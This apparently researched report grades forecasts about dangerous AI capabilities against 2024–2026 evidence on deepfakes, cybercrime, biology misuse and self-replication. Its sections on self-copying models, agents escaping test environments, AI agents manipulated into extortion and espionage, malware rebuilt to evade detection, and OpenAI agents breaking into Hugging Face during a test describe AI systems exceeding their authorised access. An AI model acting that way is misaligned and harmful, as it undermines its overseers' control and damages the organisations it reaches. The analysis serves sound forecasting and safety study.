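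The best-known check on these warnings is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every use of AI in the 2024 elections that *Wired* magazine had collected worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he typed. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of American election misinformation in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

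The most notorious AI fake was a January 2024 robocall in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, but nobody repeated the trick. AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of that autumn, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief.

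This evidence has limits. *Wired* could collect only the cases somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan were partly assessing their own forecast, having predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. Their cost estimates show that the deceivers did not need AI, but not that the fakes had no effect. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Still, radical disruption in several countries would be hard to miss, even with an incomplete list. The closest case is Romania, whose constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. That was one country, and the reports centred more on coordinated accounts and paid promotion than on AI fakes.

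The forecast that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections was wrong. People who expected campaigns to use a lot of AI were right, but they expected it too early. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. The 2026 spending seems to have had little effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, names James Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026, and he won his Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the fakes.

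People have repeatedly warned about AI disinformation, including when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. A month before the 2026 midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024 "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'" and repeated the warning for 2026. A warning about a new election is a new forecast, so a scorer should count it as a separate miss if it does not come true.

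### Models that copy themselves

In April 2024, Dario Amodei forecast that ASL-4 could come at any time from 2025 to 2028. The forecast was partly about self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. He described ASL-4 models as "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild", according to a blog's copy of the interview, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. The website Futurism ran a headline that models could do this by the next year, omitting "pretty close" and all but the earliest date in his range. This Week Health reproduced the headline in *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*.

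Laboratory tests have since made the copying half of the forecast look reasonable. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models had to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of the 36 attempts in which it did not refuse. The Claude models copied a different, freely downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a small model whose weights anyone can download copied itself in a third of its attempts. In a separate run, it spread through three servers on three continents in under three hours after a single instruction from the researchers.

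Each of those servers had one easy flaw and no further defences. Anthropic's experiment that October was similarly artificial. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a simulated network of eight machines. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached every machine in four of five trials, while smaller models managed many of the steps but could not combine them. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the testers had launched the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the machines without passwords. He is right that the experiment is weak evidence about protected devices, although many cheap household devices are poorly protected.

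Neither experiment tested whether copies could survive in the wild, where they would have to find new machines faster than owners and security companies removed them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities reliably, over long periods and in real environments. The chain of three servers weakens that judgement only slightly. By October, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical.

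The deadline in Amodei's forecast has therefore not passed. The headline's version came too early, since the best model in the tests by Air and colleagues at the end of 2025 succeeded in only 16% of attempts on undefended targets. It may also prove wrong. A developer's declaration is unlikely to settle the question, because Air and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI still treats replication as a criterion for releasing a model.

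Zhou and Freeman (2026) make a more precise forecast, which is due very soon. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they extrapolate from past progress to predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026. They published on 12 October, so the usual margin runs out around 20 January 2027.

### Criminal chatbots and attacks with many deaths

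In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext drew attention to WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on criminal forums as a ChatGPT without restrictions. It could write convincing fraudulent emails, but it had little impact even though it had no safeguards. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was far weaker than ChatGPT, and the seller closed it within weeks.

The alarm had no deadline, but it was about a danger that had supposedly already arrived. Better evidence came later, with the criminal AI tools on sale by February 2026 and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that November. The alarm was right about the danger but about two and a half years early.

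Dated predictions of an AI-assisted attack with many deaths are rare. One that failed was the newspaper version of Amodei's 2023 testimony, which had bioweapons arriving within two years. In 2025, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that "really dangerous AI capabilities" that could cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed to be coming "this year". Jessica Taylor graded this prediction "likely false" in *2025 in AI predictions*.

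Brundage predicted an ability rather than an attack, so the absence of hundreds of deaths doesn't show that he was wrong. The flaws that Mythos Preview found could plausibly have caused billions in damage if attackers had used them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Even if Brundage made his prediction on the first day of 2025, his margin ended with March 2026, so his forecast was slightly too early. If the model had the ability before Anthropic announced it, he may have been on time.

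Taylor graded predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. She warns of a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions.

| Statement | Date | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" | January 2024 | January 2026 | Recorded misuse | Few AI fakes, and cheap to make without AI | Wrong as a forecast about AI; "may" cannot be scored |
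| Various: 2024 as the "first AI election" | Before November 2024 | November 2024 | Recorded use | Spending on AI advertisements over 3,000 times higher in 2026 | Right but too fast about use, wrong about effect |
| Amodei: models "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild" | April 2024 | End of 2028 | Test score | Copying shown on easy targets, survival not shown | Not yet due |
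| Headline version: "by next year" | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Test score | 16% success at best on easy targets | Too fast, possibly wrong |
| Zhou and Freeman: small models will match GLM-5.2 at replication | October 2026 | End of 2026 | Test score | None yet | Not yet due |
| Alarm over WormGPT | July 2023 | None | Recorded misuse | Closed within weeks; more useful tools on sale by 2026 | Right but too fast |
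| Brundage: "really dangerous AI capabilities" | 2025 | End of 2025 | Test score | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Right but slightly too fast on damage, unproven on deaths |

### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

None of these statements can be rated "prevented". The warning about biological weapons comes closest, because Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards and no publicly known attack followed. However, the lack of a known attack may be due to the safeguards, or there may never have been much to prevent.

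Suppose believers put the chance of an attack over some period at 20% without safeguards and 2% with them, while sceptics put it close to zero either way. A period with no attack would then favour the sceptics by 100 to 80 without safeguards, but by only 100 to 98 with them, which is almost no evidence.

Open-weight models could provide better evidence, because users can remove their safeguards and no company can cut off access. If such models matched the ability that developers were guarding in 2025, and several years passed without an attack, it would be hard to credit the developers' safeguards rather than something else, such as a lack of motive, materials or skill. An attack using an open-weight model would support the original warning.

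*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. OpenAI stopped it, but legitimate outlets had already published some of the copy. The case shows that people do try to use AI for propaganda, but nobody knows whether this operation would have changed any votes. Companies choose which cases to publish, so a full count of serious attempts, including those they noticed too late, would be far more useful than a few published successes.

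Cases where safeguards failed can help show whether a predicted harm was prevented or the prediction was wrong. The Brennan Center, where Ahmed works, found in October 2026 that chatbots would still make fake election images. If the midterms were not disrupted, the chatbots' safeguards are a poor explanation. Other deterrents may have had some effect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers mostly use AI in obvious or promotional ways, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The consultant behind the fake Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. But would-be deceivers could still use cheap fakes, so these deterrents cannot be the main reason the elections went ahead undisturbed.

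Tests with the safeguards off are the safest source of evidence about dangerous capabilities. Amodei said in 2024 that he hoped for a convincing demonstration of the dangers "without something actually bad happening". Tests on simulated networks have come close to providing one for hacking. The mid-2025 laboratory trial in biology used unfiltered chatbots, and its null result is evidence against the more alarming claims about the models of that time.

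### What a false alarm costs

Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly that alarm about AI directs attention to the wrong problem. They blame political misinformation on polarisation, distrust and the decline of journalism, which a rule about deepfakes would not fix. Alarm may also increase the "liar's dividend", since a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated if voters expect fakes everywhere.

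In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticises people who had earlier called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and argues that the backlash polarised the subject. By his account, governments were paying less attention to the risks in 2026, when the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

The usual reply is that failing to prepare for a catastrophe does far more harm than taking a needless precaution. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than that, even though there is a 95% chance that no attack would have happened without it. If a warning that does not come true also does $1 billion of harm by making people ignore the next one, the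 precaution is still worth about $1.5 billion.

The reply holds only if the numbers are roughly right. If the true chance were 0.1%, the same precaution would be worth $50 million before counting any loss of trust, so critics can fairly ask where the 5% came from. The precaution also has to work. In the American count, even a perfect block on AI-generated content would have removed only about one fake in eight, and their makers could have switched to making fakes without AI.

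A warning that gives an event a 5% chance may still have been accurate if the event does not happen. Only a long run of such warnings could show that 5% was too high. If the figure were accurate for each of 100 unrelated events, there would be only about a 0.6% chance that none of them happened.

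## Forecast capabilities compared with recorded misuse

By late 2026 criminals and spies were using AI to steal data, money and identities, but nobody was publicly known to have used it to kill large numbers of people. Models can do far more than this record of harm suggests. Some of the gap is real, and some exists because nobody counts AI misuse well.

### What each source leaves out

AI developers publish the most detailed accounts of misuse, because they can read what a suspicious customer typed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so counting them can't show whether misuse is rising. A developer also can't monitor people once they switch to a model on their own computers. One consultant used Claude to build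 a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account did not stop it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how much of the world's malware involves AI.

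Police figures rely on reports from victims, who seldom know what tools the criminal used. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints, defined as those whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Sixteen ransomware complaints met that definition, with total losses of $0. Those victims probably gave no figure, as the FBI notes that some organisations don't. It also notes that its ransomware losses exclude lost business and repairs. Insurers' figures are narrower still, because they cover only policyholders who made a claim.

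Incident databases rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's entry for a 2025 espionage campaign, *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025), is a trade article that repeats Anthropic's account, so a scorer who used both the database and that account could count one case twice. Undetected attacks are also missing from every source.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

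Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more.

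If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, about 0.04% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. The case is better evidence of how much work one person could do by then than of large-scale harm.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security specialists were sceptical of that figure, which outsiders cannot verify because only Anthropic has the full records. Even at 90%, people did some of the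 work, so the campaign does not contradict the NCSC's judgement of May 2025 that a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely by 2027.

In August, Anthropic predicted that attacks run by AI would become more common. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company singled out how quickly the abilities behind such attacks had developed "at scale".

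### Hacking and fraud in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had found spies, criminals and political activists working in the same way. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence gathering, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they couldn't. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

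Fraud needed much less skill. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude posing as a person. In two weeks in April, these profiles generated about 2.36 million messages and reached at least 25,000 people. Research on persuasion has concentrated on whether AI can beat the best human persuaders, but this business needed only a cheap one that could work continuously.

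### Five scientists, and no known weapon

The same Anthropic report describes five cases of researchers using Claude for biology work that could have supported weapons development. Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property.

| Research | Claude's part | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application; the platform's developer then sent such requests to a rival's model |
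| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the researcher on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | None, because the work aimed to weaken the virus |
| An atlas of venom toxins | Helped to build it, along with software for optimising toxins | Largely none, by design |
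| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Largely none, by design |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way". The company was suspicious partly because the researchers had been secretive, getting around its ban on users in their countries, and partly because one project was linked to a military institute.

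Neither is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), pointed out that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that the American military also studies infectious diseases. He thought the secrecy could equally have come from scientists trying to get access to the best tools for their careers.

These cases therefore do not count as recorded misuse of the kind people forecast, and they do not measure uplift, although Anthropic judged its help in the bird flu case to be limited and mainly clerical. The people asking for help were working scientists, some of whom probably already had the materials, whereas laboratory trials have mostly tested beginners.

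### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an operation that had begun in June. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The next day Eric Schiffer, the expert quoted in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), treated the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking. After Binance published its findings, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argued that the only new element was the hackers' use of Binance's own AI. They used it on 20 October as one step in reaching two more engineers'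 computers. He said of the other steps, which included a malicious file and reused passwords, "None of it required a model".

Segal is more convincing on the public evidence. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers also took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, when models were much worse at hacking. But his argument shows only that the thieves did not need AI. They could still have used it to write the malicious file or the recruiter's messages, and Binance's investigators would have had no easy way to tell. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, which gives him a reason to stress the fake interview.

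The theft caused harm on a very large scale, but AI's known contribution was small, so the full $6.3 billion should not count in favor of a forecast of AI-driven harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the break-in was an accident rather than misuse. It is relevant to forecasts about whether companies can control their models, and it shows that agents can get into a real company's systems, not only simulated ones.

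Some questions cover accidents and misuse together, such as the LEAP question about a major harm event, which includes any event driven by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The median expert gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. Combined with the 62% chance by 2050, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035.

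### Losses reported to the FBI

Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025.

| Year | Reported losses | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, by about 27% a year over the next three years compared with about 57% a year over the previous two. The pandemic may have inflated the earlier growth, and AI may have kept the later growth from slowing further, but the totals alone aren't enough to establish either.

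Losses in the AI-related complaints came to $893 million, or 4% of the 2025 total. Even if there had been no such losses in 2022, the $893 million would account for only about 8% of the rise since then. Many victims probably do not realise that AI was involved, which is why SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". It is not strictly a floor, because the FBI's definition could also cover a fraud that merely promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the fraudster never used AI.

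The FBI makes a weaker argument about investment fraud. Victims linked $632 million of their losses to AI, out of more than $8 billion, and the FBI treats the difference as a sign that many victims did not notice the AI. But a difference this large would also appear if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times the reported total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation worked from the FBI's data and seems to have multiplied both figures by about the same factor, so its estimates provide little independent evidence about AI's share of the losses.

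The FBI total is also a poor test of forecasts about hacking, because fraud made up 85% of it and reported ransomware losses were only $32 million.

### Forecasts of cybercrime losses to 2031

LEAP's experts forecast the FBI total under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The last column shows what the total would be if its average growth from 2022 to 2025 continued.

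| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Recent trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

By 2031, even the forecast for the rapid scenario is below the trend. The experts therefore expected growth to slow however AI developed, although in the rapid scenario they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. Slower growth is plausible, since no crime can keep doubling every three years for long. It is stranger that, in the rapid scenario, losses jump by 48% in 2026 but grow by only about 12% a year after 2028, when AI would be at its most capable.

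The Binance theft could distort the first result, because it is about as large as the $6 billion difference between the two forecasts for 2026. It will probably not appear in the total, though. Losses from all data breaches reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $435 million, so that category cannot have included that year's larger Bybit theft. A scorer should still check whether the total includes the Binance theft before attributing a high figure for 2026 to AI.

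| Source and date | Statement | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Attacks run by AI will "become increasingly common" | None | Recorded misuse | Found among spies, criminals and activists by September 2026 | Right so far, on Anthropic's own evidence |
| LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | Reported losses of $25 billion or $31 billion in 2026 | End of 2026 | Harm at scale | FBI report due in 2027 | Not yet due |
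| Schiffer, October 2026 | A coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" | None | Recorded misuse | None yet | Cannot be scored |

### Why there is less harm than ability

There are five common explanations for the gap, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few people want to cause mass harm | Theft and spying grow, but attempts at mass killing stay rare | Consistent |
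| Physical steps remain | Harm comes first in crimes that need only a computer | Consistent |
| Safeguards work | Misuse moves to weaker or less protected models | Partly confirmed |
| Adoption lags | Attackers catch up with existing models, even without new ones | Confirmed for hacking |
| Cases go unseen | The number of known cases jumps when someone starts looking | Confirmed |

A lack of motive and the difficulty of laboratory work would both keep biological attacks rare, so the absence of attacks doesn't show which matters more. Failed attempts could show this, because if laboratory work is the main obstacle, police should occasionally catch people who tried to make a weapon with AI's help and got stuck. None of Anthropic's five cases fits that description.

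There is some historical evidence that a lack of motive limits misuse. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes the Rajneeshee cult, which had a fairly sophisticated medical laboratory in 1984 and used salmonella to contaminate salad bars in ten restaurants. The cult wanted to make voters too ill to take part in a local election, not to kill large numbers of people. But one cult is very little evidence, and a single group with worse intentions would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

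Plenty of people do want help with conventional weapons. Anthropic found customers using Claude to write software for a drone swarm and for a guided rocket, which a group in Yemen tested in the field. These customers already had the hardware and the expertise, as the physical explanation would predict. If the same is true of biology, the first people AI seriously helps to make a biological weapon will probably already work in a laboratory.

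Safeguards had a visible effect in 2026, but they often just diverted people to other models. The bird flu researcher had to use weaker models, and the chikungunya platform switched to a competitor's. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its operator was back within days. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but was less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

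Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. This is limited evidence that safeguards work, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months Anthropic covered. A second year with as little misuse, or a sharp rise in misuse once open-weight models are as capable, would be much better evidence.

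The clearest change was a shorter delay before attackers adopted AI methods. In November 2025, Anthropic first described an attack run largely by its model. Within ten months, it had found the method in every class of attacker it investigated, and software for running such attacks was free to download. Attackers had still not been seen using the strongest models, which by December could take over a hardened test network. More harm may therefore follow even if developers release nothing new. There is no comparable sign that the gap between capabilities and recorded misuse narrowed in biology.

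Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap between forecasts and recorded misuse comes from better records. The FBI had no figure for AI-related losses until it started counting them, and it then reported $893 million. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish evidence of possible biological misuse on its own platform. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Other developers may well find similar cases if they look. Unseen cases are unlikely to explain the absence of mass deaths, because people would notice those, though investigators might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one.

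## Whether the errors lean towards underestimation

Overall, the forecasts of dangerous capabilities don't clearly lean towards underestimation or overestimation. Of the 23 that have both a deadline and a verdict, five underestimated the pace, 11 got the timing right and seven overestimated the pace. Forecasters who missed had usually expected too little when the outcome was a test score, but always too much when it was measured uplift or recorded misuse.

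The table counts each statement once, at the lowest level of evidence where it has a verdict. An official judgement that an event would not happen counts as on time if the event had not happened by the deadline. For events that did happen, a survey probability below 50% counts as too slow and one above 50% counts as on time. The table leaves out undated statements, which excludes most public warnings and reassurances.

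| Level of evidence | Kind of forecaster | Too slow | On time | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | AI Digest respondents | Cybench hacking score | | |
| Test score | Biology experts and superforecasters | Virology Capabilities Test | | |
| Test score | Company leaders and staff | Graham on rivals to Mythos Preview | Amodei's Senate testimony | |
| Test score | Independent AI researchers | | *AI 2027* on a "good hacker" | Brundage on dangerous capabilities |
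| Test score | Governments | NCSC on automated attacks | UK paper on automated hacking by 2025; NCSC on novices' lateral movement | |
| Test score | Headline writers | | | Models that copy themselves by 2025 |
| Measured uplift | Biology experts and superforecasters | | | Active Site trial |
| Measured uplift | Independent forecaster | | | Help for novices by late 2025 |
| Developer's declaration | AI Digest respondents | OpenAI's CBRN rating | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating; its autonomy rating | |
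| Developer's declaration | Companies and their leaders | | Amodei on ASL-3; Anthropic on its next model; OpenAI on "upcoming" models | Google on cyberattacks |
| Recorded misuse | Governments | | NCSC on advanced uses before 2025; UK paper on physical barriers | |
| Recorded misuse | Headline writers | | | Bioweapons within two years |
| Recorded misuse | Surveyed experts and commentators | | | AI disruption of the 2024 elections |
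| Harm at scale | All | None due | None due | None due |

Two of the seven forecasts that were too fast are headlines that exaggerated what Dario Amodei had said. Without them, five forecasts were too fast and five were too slow.

### Testing for a lean

A sign test checks whether errors fall on one side more often than chance would explain. It ignores the size of each error and leaves out forecasts that were on time. In a made-up example, 11 forecasts miss, and nine of them are too slow. If each miss were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, all 2^11 = 2,048 possible patterns would be equally likely. Exactly nine misses are too slow in 55 of these patterns, ten in 11 patterns, and all 11 in one. The chance of nine or more is therefore 67/2,048, or about 3%. If a lean the other way would have been just as interesting, the probability doubles to about 6.5%.

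The actual split of five against seven is far from statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that uneven 77% of the time. The difference between levels of evidence is more suggestive. Leaving out declarations, there were ten errors, six of them on test scores, and all four slow errors were among those six. If the slow errors had fallen at random among the ten, this would happen about 7% of the time (15 of 210 possible arrangements). But the pattern was visible before anyone chose the statistical test, so the 7% makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

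### Why a lopsided count can mislead

A sign test assumes that the errors are independent, and these are not. Both misses on measured uplift depend on the same laboratory trial. If the 11 misses in the invented example reflected only three separate surprises, the evidence would be far weaker, because three surprises would all point towards underestimation one time in eight by chance. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations in the field's records also depended heavily on a few sources.

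Undecided cases can by themselves make forecast errors appear to lean in one direction. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) scored two surveys that asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 survey looked much worse, because nine milestones arrived sooner than its respondents expected and none arrived later. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all nine milestones would arrive early only once in 512 tries.

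But every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, and Alexander was writing in June 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The nine were not separate surprises either, since ChatGPT accounted for five and three had happened before the survey began. The size of the errors is better evidence than their number. Respondents had expected the five tasks to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT did them about three months later.

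The unresolved forecasts in the pooled table could move the count either way. *AI 2027*'s description of a model that can copy itself onto other servers and hide there, if read strictly, can now only be on time or too fast. The same is true of Amodei's testimony if it is judged by measured uplift. Biology experts expected most of the 13 capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and any of those that arrive in the next couple of years will add to the slow column.

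Which forecasts people remember also affects which way the errors seem to lean. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions, and only one had come true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four overestimated the speed of progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are usually about something dramatic happening soon, so the ones that miss are almost always too early. Starting from surprising events and looking for people who failed to foresee them would instead make the errors lean towards underestimation.

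### The 2022 tournament

Surveys with questions fixed in advance avoid much of this selection. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to AI progress that later occurred.

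| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they were not independent. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were gives a chance of all four happening of about 1 in 32,000 from the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 from the experts', which makes the forecasts look much worse than they were. Even one surprise with a probability near 10% is a poor result, though.

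The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Both rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

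A trend line appears to have come closer than a survey panel to predicting when AI would match superforecasters. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared the two on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in about 15 months. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, they had probably closed it by July 2026. Members of LEAP, the institute's recurring survey panel, had predicted later dates, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

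Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes how much the result means. The company, whose business is built on superforecasters, points out that superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard and were almost 50% more accurate on questions taken from prediction markets. It also notes that the harder, longer-range questions have not resolved. If the superforecasters prove more accurate on those, the LEAP medians may look better.

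### Mathematics and programming

The largest errors were about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first answers from LEAP's 339 experts. The best score on FrontierMath was then 19%. The median expert expected it to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

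Part of that jump came from fixes to the test. Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy's blog, describes an audit that found errors in 42% of the original problems, and scores rose after Epoch AI corrected or removed them. The 2025 forecasts were about the uncorrected test, on which a score of 94% may have been impossible. But even on that version, models improved faster than forecast. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 50% before the correction, and the public's median forecast was that models would not reach that score until 2030.

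Researchers' forecasts were further off for famous open problems. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving such a problem, for example one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, roughly 28 years earlier. LEAP's experts had come closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, although a quarter of them gave 30% or less.

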